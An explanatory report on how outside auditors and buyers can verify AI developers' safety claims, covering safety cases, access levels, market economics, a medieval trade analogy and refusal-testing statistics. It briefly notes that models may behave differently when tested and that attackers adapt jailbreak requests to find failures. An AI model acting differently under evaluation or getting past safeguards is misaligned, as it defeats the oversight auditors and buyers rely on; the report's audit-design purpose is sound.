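# How AI Developers Can Make Safety Claims Verifiable to Outside Auditors and Buyers

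## What makes a safety claim verifiable, and who needs to check it?

Companies that build AI models regularly tell the public, customers and governments that their models are safe. They make these claims in system cards and model cards (documents that describe a model's behaviour and risks), published safety policies and sales negotiations. A safety claim is any statement a company makes about how its model behaves, what safeguards surround it, or how the company manages risk. Most of the evidence for these claims stays inside the company, so outsiders usually cannot see the test questions, the raw results or the model's inner workings, and many would lack the expertise to interpret them.

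Other industries have partly solved the same problem. Investors rely on accountants who audit companies' books, and shoppers rely on laboratories that test appliances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes something similar for the most advanced AI developers, and observes that AI systems currently face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. But auditors can only check claims that are specific enough to be false, and much of what developers publish is too vague.

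### From "our model is safe" to a checkable claim

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a verifiable claim: a falsifiable statement whose likely truth can be assessed using evidence and arguments. The claim therefore has to be precise enough that some observation would count against it, and outsiders need access to the relevant evidence. The definition does not require mathematical proof. For most claims about AI, evidence can only make the claim more or less likely, and the attainable level of certainty varies between claims.

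One of the report's sample claims is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which a developer could identifiably break. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, and it is hard to say what would break that. "Our model is safe" has the same problem as the second claim because it doesn't specify which model, which harm, how often or under what conditions.

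Take an invented case. A developer sells an AI assistant to a hospital group and tells it that the deployed model refuses at least 99% of a defined class of dangerous requests. Suppose the class consists of requests for practical help in making or spreading any agent on an agreed list of toxins and pathogens, and the contract says what counts as a refusal. Now somebody could prove the developer wrong. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, suggests asking what exactly the developer claims, what it actually tested, and what evidence connects the two. In the hospital's case these questions expose several conditions, all of which must hold:

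1. **The test.** The test requests represent the whole class, disguised and reworded versions included, and the graders use the agreed meaning of "refusal".
2. **The result.** The developer really obtained the figure, reported all its runs and not just the best one, and used enough requests. A spotless run on 100 requests is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 3%.
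3. **The model tested.** The developer ran the test on the version it names, and not on an earlier or specially tuned one.
4. **The model served.** That same version answers the hospital's staff. Serving a different or altered one is model substitution.
5. **The safeguards switched on.** Any filters or standing instructions that helped to produce the 99% also run in the hospital's installation.

If any one condition fails, the claim is unsupported. For example, the hospital can't rely on an excellent test result if its doctors use a different model from the one tested.

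A precise claim can also leave out important problems. The 99% claim covers neither wrong dosage advice nor leaked patient records, and a model that also refused every legitimate question from a toxicologist could still meet it. Brundage and colleagues concede in the 2020 report that some important claims cannot be verified at all. A hospital that looks only at what it can check may therefore overlook questions that matter more to it.

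### Five kinds of claim

The hospital's sentence combines different kinds of claims, and a real contract would add more. Separating them is useful because evidence for one kind rarely supports another.

| Kind of claim | In the hospital's case | What evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The model refuses 99% of the listed requests | Test results for a fixed version |
| Safeguards | A filter screens every request and every answer | Configuration records; attempts to get past the filter |
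| Company process | A safety team reviewed the results before release | Internal records; staff interviews |
| Identity of the deployed model | The hospital's queries reach the tested version | Technical evidence from the servers |
| Future conduct | The developer will retest after every update and report any drop | At first none; later, what the developer did |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that third-party assessments dealt mostly with what models can do and, increasingly, with what they tend to do. Assessors paid much less attention to company governance and to safeguards that operate outside the model. Claims about which model is deployed also go out of date quickly, because companies often update their systems without giving outsiders the access to reassess them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses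 a possible remedy, a certificate in a public registry that would let a customer confirm that the system answering its queries is the one an auditor examined. The work lists this as an open research problem.

A promise about future conduct can't be confirmed on the day a company makes it, but it can still be precise. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also said it would not use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Both promises contain numbers and either could turn out false, but only people who can see Anthropic's computing records could tell when a training run began or how a model was used in those 14 days.

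*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On securing model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies received zero. The scores rest on public disclosures, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company that received zero had poor security or had good security and did not disclose it.

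### What each outsider needs to know

The hospital's managers must decide whether to connect the assistant to their systems, on what conditions, and who pays if the claim proves false. They need a reliable, current conclusion about their own installation, not thousands of test transcripts. Brundage and colleagues argue in the 2026 proposal that shared independent assessments would save each buyer from having to investigate separately. Such assessments would also document that the buyer took reasonable care, which matters while the legal standard of care for deploying these systems is unsettled.

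An auditor needs far more: the test protocol, the raw outputs, version records, the configuration of the live service and access to staff. The same proposal distinguishes evaluation, which measures a property, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Sending the model 2,000 requests and counting refusals is evaluation, while verifying the developer's statement to the hospital, including all its conditions, takes records as well as tests. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels for how thoroughly an audit rules out error or deception.

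Insurers need more than a failure rate to price the risk of failure. They also need to know how many dangerous requests arrive, what each failure costs, and whether one flaw would produce claims from every hospital that uses the same model. These figures must be comparable across developers. Some insurers have excluded AI-related harm altogether, which Brundage and colleagues attribute to risks that are novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised.

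Officials have to protect people who never signed a contract with the developer, and decide whether a statement is misleading or breaches a duty. They often lack the staff to do this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies probably can't investigate misleading disclosures about training data, because they have too little AI expertise.

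Publishing everything would not meet all these needs. Some details are legitimately confidential, and some are dangerous to release. For example, attackers could copy requests from a public list of those that got past the hospital's assistant.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and the safety case

Test results can't be used to judge a claim until someone explains how they bear on it. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence set out that explanation using the claims, arguments and evidence framework, which Brundage and colleagues described in 2020 as an inspiration for their approach to AI. A claim is an assertion about a system, and may rest on smaller subclaims. Evidence, such as test data or design records, is the basis for accepting the claim. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. A claim that the developer asserts without justification is an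 assumption.

In the hospital's case, the five conditions listed earlier become subclaims. Suppose the evidence for the refusal rate is a test in which the model answered 10 of 2,000 requests and refused the other 99.5%. The developer might argue that this rate estimates the rate for the whole defined class, because the testers drew the requests at random from that class. A critic can accept every number and still reject this argument, because people who want to misuse the assistant keep rewording their requests until something works. To answer the critic, the developer needs evidence from testers who tried hard to break the model.

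A safety case extends this method to a whole system. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI researchers took them up seriously around 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies.

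*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) addresses a problem close to the hospital's. It shows how a developer could argue that misuse of an AI assistant stays below a risk threshold, and it states its assumptions openly. Much of a safety case's value to outsiders is that they can see which assumptions to challenge. For example, the paper assumes that the release of a jailbreak, a technique for defeating safeguards, does not change how often people attempt misuse. A reader can doubt that without access to the model, since a well-publicised jailbreak might well attract new attempts.

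Feakins and his co-authors, who come from safety engineering, think AI safety cases leave out part of that field's method. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because test planes did not crash. AI safety cases mostly argue from tests run near release. In one published example, they found a claim of no risk of novel cyberattack supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality. They also report a harsher objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

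The technology is part of the problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the traditional way of building a safety case assumes clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas an AI model's behaviour varies with its prompts and changes with further training. Feakins and colleagues reply that the older lessons still apply, above all the rule that a safety case runs from early development until the system is retired. That seems right at least for the hospital, because its supplier may change the model several times during one contract.

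AI developers have only recently begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) listed them among the new processes the company had introduced. A safety case that circulates only inside a company can improve the company's decisions, but a buyer such as a hospital cannot check it.

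### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

What outsiders can check depends on what the developer lets them reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three grades of access to a model:

- **Black-box access** lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs, sometimes together with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers).
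- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text.
- **White-box access** opens the model in full, including its weights and internal calculations, and allows the evaluator to train it further.

Each higher level of access can reveal things that the level below misses. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities can tell a firm refusal from near-compliance, even when the transcripts are identical. One with white-box access can retrain the model to find out whether it still has dangerous knowledge behind its refusals. More access also increases the developer's risks, because log-probabilities can help an outsider reconstruct design details, and access to the weights creates an opportunity for theft. The paper suggests that technical controls, confidentiality agreements and on-site review could contain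 most of these risks.

They are right to treat information about the model and time to work on it as separate dimensions. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even complete white-box access to the tested model would not show the hospital which model answers its queries, so somebody also has to examine the live service.

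Papers define these access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, counts a business that deploys another company's model as a grey-box investigator because it holds the logs and system prompts. The hospital would have grey-box access by that definition and black-box access by the one used here. Most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Readers of an evaluation often cannot tell what access the evaluator had, because most of the reports that *Audit Cards* (2025) examined omitted its level and type.

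### What happens when buyers cannot check

Suppose the hospital cannot check any of the safety claims. The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* analyses this situation, with used cars as its main example. Only sellers know which cars are bad, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find the price too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale, a process economists call adverse selection.

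To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all developers are careful and spend $80,000 a year to supply a safe assistant, while the other half are careless and spend $30,000. A hospital would pay up to $100,000 for the careful product and $40,000 for the careless one, so if it could tell them apart, both kinds of developer could sell at a profit. But it can't tell them apart, because both claim "99%" and can do so without spending anything. The hospital will therefore offer at most the average value, $70,000. That is less than the careful developers spend, so they leave. The hospital realizes that only careless developers remain and cuts its offer to $40,000. The careful developers could have stayed only if they had made up at least two thirds of the market.

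The careful product is worth $20,000 more than it costs, so a test that only careful developers can pass would let the trade go ahead if the test cost less than $20,000.

Brundage and colleagues argue that markets for advanced AI are prone to adverse selection because responsible developers bear higher safety costs, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less. *Don't Trust the Process* notes that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent their systems, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier. Both arguments are based on incentives, and neither work measures the size of the effect. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names can counteract adverse selection, and large AI developers have reputations to lose. But reputation works less well when failures are rare or customers never notice them.

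### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, showed that sellers who can prove their quality at no cost will disclose it without being legally required to, because buyers treat silence as a sign of low quality. They assumed that sellers could stay silent but not lie. Imagine four developers whose models refuse 99%, 95%, 90% and 80% of dangerous requests, and a hospital that will pay $1,000 per percentage point. If all four stay silent, the hospital assumes the average, 91%, and pays $91,000. The developers at 99% and 95% would earn more by publishing their rates, so they do. The average among the silent drops to 85%, and now the developer at 90% gains by publishing too. Only the developer at 80% is still silent, and the hospital correctly infers its rate.

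If this described the AI industry, buyers would need little help. Several of its assumptions fail.

Proving a safety claim costs money. Suppose it costs $6,000 in the same example. The top two developers still publish, but the developer at 90% would be left with $84,000 after paying for proof, compared with $85,000 if it stayed silent. It therefore stays silent, as does the worst developer, and buyers can't tell the two apart.

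Developers do not fully understand the quality of their own systems, either. Brundage and colleagues give this as a reason for outside audits, and a developer that never ran the relevant test has no bad result to hide. Developers also withhold details of chemical and biological threats because publishing them could help attackers, and a buyer cannot easily tell that motive from embarrassment. Buyers can notice a missing disclosure only if they know what the developer could have disclosed, and a hospital may not know which tests exist. Finally, the 1981 result assumes that nobody makes false statements, but an AI developer can make a claim that nobody is able to check instead of staying silent.

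### How many published claims can outsiders check?

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often outsiders can verify AI developers' claims. It examines whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury scored each claim on a six-field rubric designed to capture whether it is reproducible. Only 21% (about 13 claims) were directly verifiable.

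The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the evaluation. Any of these could make the hospital's claim unverifiable. The developer might never define "dangerous", might omit how many attempts testers made at each request, or might keep the test set private. Better drafting would fix the first two problems and take almost no extra effort. Private test sets are harder to address, because publishing the questions can spoil the test or spread dangerous material.

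Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and the 21% should be read cautiously. With only 61 claims, sampling error alone would allow a true share of anywhere from about 13% to 33%, even if the claims were drawn at random. The study also used its own rubric, and a different one might produce a different figure. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true.

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a different measure, rating 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Overall, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no substantiation. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies' headline figures are not directly comparable, because a claim can have decent support even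 if an outsider can't reproduce it, and because HELM's reports are not developers' own statements. Both studies judged claims by published material. An auditor with access to the test set, the protocol and the logs might confirm or refute many of the claims that failed.

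## How did merchants who were strangers come to rely on each other's claims?

Medieval merchants had a problem much like the hospital's. At a trade fair, a buyer might inspect a sample of cloth and then pay a seller he had never met for fifty bales to be delivered later. If the bales turned out worse than the sample, the seller could already be home in a distant city, out of reach of the local court. Long-distance trade grew anyway, and scholars disagree about whether governments or the merchants' own arrangements made this possible. The answer bears on whether AI companies and their customers can make safety claims reliable by voluntary agreement.

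### The Champagne fairs

*What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) describes the leading international market of thirteenth-century Europe. Six fairs a year rotated among Troyes, Provins, Lagny and Bar-sur-Aube, four towns in the county of Champagne. Each lasted about six weeks, so trade hardly ever stopped. Flemish and French merchants sold cloth and wool, Italians and Provençals sold spices and luxuries, and many of them also lent money or bought on credit.

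Trade between strangers needs somebody to do three jobs. The owner of a shared venue brings traders together and decides whom to admit. A judge hears complaints and decides whether a trader broke a promise and what he owes. A record-keeper tells traders, before they agree on a deal, how the other party has behaved. One person can do all three jobs, but the jobs can be separated. A market's court may settle disputes without traders in the next town hearing of its rulings, and a modern credit bureau keeps records without judging disputes.

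Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, built a mathematical model inspired by the fairs. In the model, one person acts as judge and record-keeper but cannot seize property or imprison anyone. Under certain conditions, strangers still deal honestly.

### Why a stranger would cheat

Two merchants exchange promises, and each can keep or break his own. The sums below, in silver pennies, are invented but fit the model's rules.

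| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **You are honest** | You earn 100 | You lose 200 |
| **You cheat** | You earn 300 | You earn 0 |

A merchant earns more by cheating, whatever the partner does. Two merchants who meet only once will therefore both cheat and earn nothing, though each would have earned 100 if both had been honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

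Merchants who often trade with each other have a reason to be honest, because a cheated partner can retaliate. Milgrom and colleagues prove that honesty can survive even if partners change every time, provided that each merchant knows how his new partner behaved in the previous trade. If that partner cheated, the merchant cheats him as punishment. Suppose merchants value a penny from their next trade at 0.8 pennies today (the longer they wait between trades, the lower this figure). A cheat gains an extra 200 pennies now, but in his next trade he loses 200 instead of earning 100. That difference of 300 is worth 240 today, so cheating doesn't pay.

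This works only if merchants learn how others have behaved, which is hard in a large community. The same paper proves that everyone always cheats when no two merchants meet twice and nobody knows anything about a partner's past.

### How the model restores honesty

The model adds a judge, whom Milgrom and colleagues call the law merchant. Historians use the same term for the commercial customs that such judges supposedly applied. Each trade now has six steps:

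1. **Query.** Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge 20 pennies to learn whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who has asked.
2. **Trade.** Each merchant keeps his promise or cheats.
3. **Appeal.** A cheated merchant can complain to the judge, at a cost of 50 pennies, but only if he made a query in step 1.
4. **Judgment.** The judge, who in this model always discovers the truth, awards the victim 200 pennies in damages.
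5. **Payment.** The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs him 250 pennies, because goods lose some of their value when he has to hand them over.
6. **Record.** If he doesn't pay, the judge records the debt permanently, and no later partner will deal honestly with him.

Honesty lasts only if no merchant can gain by deviating at any step. A merchant who cheats and then pays damages keeps 300 − 250 = 50 pennies, while an honest merchant earns 100. If the cheat refused to pay, he would lose all his future trade. Each honest trade brings in 80 pennies after the query fee, so his future trades are worth 80 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 320 pennies today. Since 320 is more than 250, he pays. The victim appeals because he spends 50 pennies to recover 200. Both merchants make their queries because a merchant who skips the query cannot appeal, and his partner will therefore cheat him.

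In general terms, let the profit from an honest trade be 1, the profit from cheating an honest partner α, the cost of a query Q, the cost of an appeal C, and today's value of one unit from the next trade δ. Let f(J) be what it costs a cheat to deliver damages of J. Honesty can sustain itself if

(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C).

The left side is the value of future trade. If damages cost the cheat more than that, he will abandon the market and the victim will get nothing. Damages must also cost him at least as much as he gained by cheating, and give the victim enough to cover the cost of the appeal. In the example, the cost to the cheat must be between 200 and 320 pennies. If a judge set it at 400 to be severe, the victim would collect nothing.

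Sometimes no penalty the judge could set would prevent cheating. If merchants traded less often and valued a penny from the next trade at only 0.6 of a penny today, their future trade would be worth 120 pennies, too little to make anyone give up a gain of 200 from cheating. Penalties would also fail if cheating earned 1,000 pennies, because the judge would need to take at least 900 from a merchant who would pay no more than 320.

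Still, the system can work even when costs are high. In the harshest case Milgrom and colleagues work out, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of an honest trade's profit, an appeal costs three times that profit, and half of whatever the cheat hands over is lost on the way. Honesty is still more profitable than cheating if merchants value the next trade at 90% or more of today's.

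Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, points out that merchants need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, not his full history. A cheat who pays the judgment can trade again with a clean record. When the system works, nobody cheats, so merchants pay only the query fee.

The model also allows an outcome in which honest trade never begins. If everyone expects to be cheated and expects cheats to ignore the judge, nobody gains by paying for a query. The model covers only one market, and Milgrom and colleagues say a weakness of their work is that it doesn't explain how news of dishonesty spread from one place to another.

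### A judge who takes bribes

A judge who keeps the records can abuse his position. In an extension of the model, the judge demands a bribe from an honest merchant, threatening to report falsely that the merchant has an unpaid judgment. The victim cannot warn anyone else.

Milgrom and colleagues find that the threat can still fail. Suppose merchants expect the judge to extort anyone who has paid him once, and to take everything that person could earn. A merchant who pays then has no future profits to protect, so his best plan is to cheat his current partner and ignore the judgment. This earns him 280 pennies after the query fee, minus the bribe. If he refuses to pay, he misses today's trade but keeps future trade worth 320 pennies, so he refuses. The judge then loses the fee for that query and has no reason to make the threat. But a somewhat larger gain from cheating would change this result.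 If cheating earned 350 pennies instead of 300, the judge could still enforce honesty among merchants, but a merchant would do better to pay a small bribe than to refuse.

Bribes from guilty merchants are harder to deal with. A merchant who has cheated and left the judgment against him unpaid can bribe the judge to hide it, then cheat again and share the proceeds. Both gain at the expense of the merchant's next partner. Milgrom and colleagues say this appears to be the most difficult problem, and they do not solve it. Certifiers who depend on fees from the companies they certify face a similar temptation.

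### Merchants who policed their own group

The economic historian Avner Greif has studied two other ways merchants could trust distant partners, neither of which requires a central judge who answers queries.

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants of the eleventh century who operated around the Muslim Mediterranean. They relied on overseas agents to receive and sell their goods, and these agents could easily steal the goods or misreport the price. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that the traders formed a coalition. Members shared news about agents, agreed on what counted as misconduct, and stopped employing any agent who had cheated one of them. When the trader Abūn ben Sadaqa was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money, merchants as far away as Sicily ended their dealings with him, according to Greif.

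In *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reject as "untenable" the claim that the Maghribis relied on informal sanctions because they lacked effective courts. They read Abūn's case as an accusation made in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place, and that he never denied that the Maghribis used courts, which could make misconduct public and settle simpler debt disputes. The two sides now differ mainly over how much informal sanctions and courts each mattered, and the surviving documents are a poor guide to that. Of 818 documents of known traders, 26 are court records, but people left these papers in a Cairo synagogue without any system, so the count can't show how often merchants sued.

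*The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* describes Greif's other case, a community responsibility system that involved whole cities. Suppose a Florentine borrows money in London and goes home without repaying. The London court seizes the goods of other Florentines in London and demands compensation from Florence. If Florence's court protects the debtor, every Florentine loses the London trade, so even a court with no sympathy for foreigners pays London and recovers the money from the debtor.

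The arrangement works only if Florence values future trade with London more than the cost of settling the dispute, and London values that trade more than the goods it could keep. It works even for a merchant on his last voyage, because his city still has future trade to lose. However, lenders must be sure of a borrower's name and home city. Greif suggests that communities could set up organisations abroad to vouch for their members' identities. The hospital similarly needs to confirm which model is answering its staff.

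There is considerable evidence that cities adopted such rules. Greif finds that 33 of the 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties up to 1300 mention them. He argues that the system declined in the late thirteenth century partly because the trade it fostered made merchant communities larger, more numerous and more varied.

Greif also criticises the law merchant model as an account of what happened, though he accepts that it shows what could have happened. Medieval officials had no reliable identity documents, so they could not easily have matched a merchant to his record. A cheat could send an agent in his place, and a local peasant could borrow once at a fair and vanish.

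### Who enforced contracts at the fairs?

Edwards and Ogilvie make a broader objection, which applies to both Milgrom and colleagues and Greif. They conclude that the Champagne fairs had no private judges. The fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues treated as private judges, were officials appointed by the counts of Champagne and later by the kings of France. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could appeal their decisions to higher state courts, as a Genoese merchant did in 1306.

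Merchants could also choose among the count's judges, town courts and church courts, which competed for fees. A priory in Provins had jurisdiction for the first seven days of the autumn fair, and its tribunal was so popular that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day. Legal historians have found no universal code of merchant law behind these courts, according to Edwards and Ogilvie, and procedure at the fairs mostly followed the ordinary law of the region.

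Edwards and Ogilvie raise different evidence against community responsibility. After about 1260, the wardens could ban all of a city's merchants if its authorities failed to make a debtor pay. But Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of such bans before that date, neither to enforce an ordinary merchant's contract, and by then the fairs had led European trade for some eighty years. The wardens also punished the court that had failed to act, which was not always the debtor's own community. In 1299–1300 they wanted London to arrest a Florentine over a debt. When London's mayor refused, they threatened to ban London's merchants, not Florence's.

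The fairs' decline supports the view that rulers mattered. France annexed Champagne in 1285. In January 1297 royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and confiscated their goods, and the crown repeatedly demanded large payments from the Italians. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 around 1310. Edwards and Ogilvie blame the initial collapse on the crown, which had stopped protecting all merchants equally, and add that later wars prevented a recovery.

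Defenders of the private account have some answers. Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official, and noted that the fairs imprisoned cheats whom they caught. They were trying to explain why a merchant would pay after he had gone home, beyond the reach of physical force. Edwards and Ogilvie give a rather similar explanation for the years before 1260. A debtor could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, which meant giving up profits he could not find elsewhere. In both accounts, the threat of losing future trade is much of the reason merchants paid.

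Leeson's *One More Time With Feeling* defends private enforcement in general, rejecting the objections that merchant law is a myth and that private arbitration always depends on the possibility of state enforcement. Greif's 2012 reply defends his work on the Maghribi traders but doesn't support the account of private judges at the Champagne fairs.

A third interpretation, in Sgard's *Global economic governance during the middle ages* (2015), is that the fairs' rulings carried weight across Europe because the fairs had market power and the French king had political leverage over distant cities. Sgard doubts that Greif's system of mutual reprisals applies, because Champagne had no substantial merchant community of its own.

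Edwards and Ogilvie have the better evidence about who the judges were, since charters and court records name the officials. The model still works as an account of incentives, but it needs historical support that the fairs do not provide. Even the paper that proposed the model acknowledges that merchants there did not have to query a judge before trading, and it relies instead on the fairs' control over who could enter.

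### What this implies for voluntary schemes

If Milgrom and colleagues are right, a voluntary scheme for AI needs no legal powers. The hospital could check a registry to see whether a developer had left any false claim uncorrected. Developers would correct their false claims to keep later customers, but only if most buyers checked the registry and refused to deal with offenders.

Greif's account of the Maghribi traders suggests that a scheme works more easily among people who already share information and agree on what counts as misconduct. Hospitals and AI developers would first have to agree on definitions, such as what counts as a refusal. An industry association could apply the idea of community responsibility by making all its members pay when one of them makes a false claim. Members would then have a reason to watch each other, but a careful developer might refuse to join because it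 would have to help pay for careless rivals' false claims.

Edwards and Ogilvie's history gives less support to schemes without official enforcement. At the fairs, officials could seize the goods of merchants who lost a case. An AI registry might add useful information to a system with that kind of enforcement, but relying on a registry to replace the system would be risky. Their history also gives reason to worry about governments that favour particular companies. On Sgard's interpretation, a scheme needs a customer that developers can't risk losing, perhaps a very large buyer.

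Voluntary arrangements are still needed where courts exist. Almendares points out that a lawsuit can cost so much that the law has little influence on behaviour, even when the victim knows where to find the cheat. A hospital with a small claim against a large developer could be in that position.

AI also may not fit the assumptions that these accounts share. In the numerical example, a victim always noticed that his partner had cheated. A cheat gains 200 pennies and risks at most the 320 that his future trade is worth, so if victims only sometimes notice, cheating pays unless they catch it at least five times in eight. The hospital may use its assistant for years without learning whether the assistant would refuse a dangerous request that no doctor ever makes.

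The incentive is even weaker when disasters are rare. If careless safety work causes a catastrophe once in every thousand sales, and each catastrophe loses the seller 320 pennies of future trade, the expected loss is about a third of a penny per sale. Saving 200 pennies on safety would be worth far more than that.

There are so few leading developers that buyers can remember their names without a record-keeper, but buyers may be unable to boycott one if they have few alternatives. The table lists possible AI counterparts to the venue, the judge and the record-keeper, along with the penalty that makes traders take them seriously.

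| Function | Possible counterpart in AI | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared venue | A marketplace or test site that admits developers who accept its rules | **Few developers:** the venue can hardly afford to exclude one |
| Judge | An arbitrator or court that rules on disputed safety claims | **Harm to third parties:** people who never bought the product have no contract to appeal under |
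| Record-keeper | A public registry of audits and uncorrected false claims | **Quality hidden even after purchase:** buyers may never discover the false claims that belong in it |
| Penalty: loss of future trade | Buyers refuse developers with uncorrected false claims | **Rare but very large losses:** the damage can far exceed the value of the developer's future sales |

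## How much can an outsider learn by testing the model alone?

A market can punish false claims only if somebody detects them. The simplest way to check a claim is black-box testing, in which an auditor sends the hospital's assistant many dangerous requests and counts the refusals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least this much access. Black-box testing gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. But it reveals little about very rare failures, and its results can mislead if the model behaves differently during tests.

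### What a clean test shows

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of all dangerous requests. If the auditor picks n requests independently and at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would see at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

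If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, that supports the claim that it fails less than 0.1% of the time. A claim of less than one failure in a million needs about three million tests without a failure. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, which is good advice for AI tests too.

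The hospital's 99% claim is fairly easy to test, since 299 clean results would be enough. Even the earlier example of 10 failures in 2,000 requests gives an upper bound of about 0.85%, which is still under 1%. But a hospital group worried about help with a pathogen may want a far lower rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test without a single failure:

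| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests would usually complete it without failing.

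### Why real tests are worth less than their number

The 3/n rule assumes independent tests, but auditors often write requests by rewording a smaller set. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. Suppose 3,000 requests consist of 300 groups of ten, with a weak correlation of 0.1 within each group (a correlation of 1 would mean the model always treats the whole group alike). A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 3,000 requests count as about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.19%.

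Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a request helps establish how a model responds to it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched its majority response over 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. But repeating one request doesn't show how the model responds to others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that one of OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. It also points out that a reported 0% can't be interpreted without the number of tests.

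Attackers cause a different problem because they do not pick requests at random. If a model fails on 0.1% of requests, somebody who tries 1,000 random ones has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. A real attacker learns from each refusal and will probably need fewer attempts. Once a method works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, so the average refusal rate no longer measures the danger.

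Auditors can imitate attackers by adapting each request to the model's last reply, but then they can't count every request as a separate test. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run only one trial. A second trial needs a different expert or a fresh random start, and it can't use anything learned in the first.

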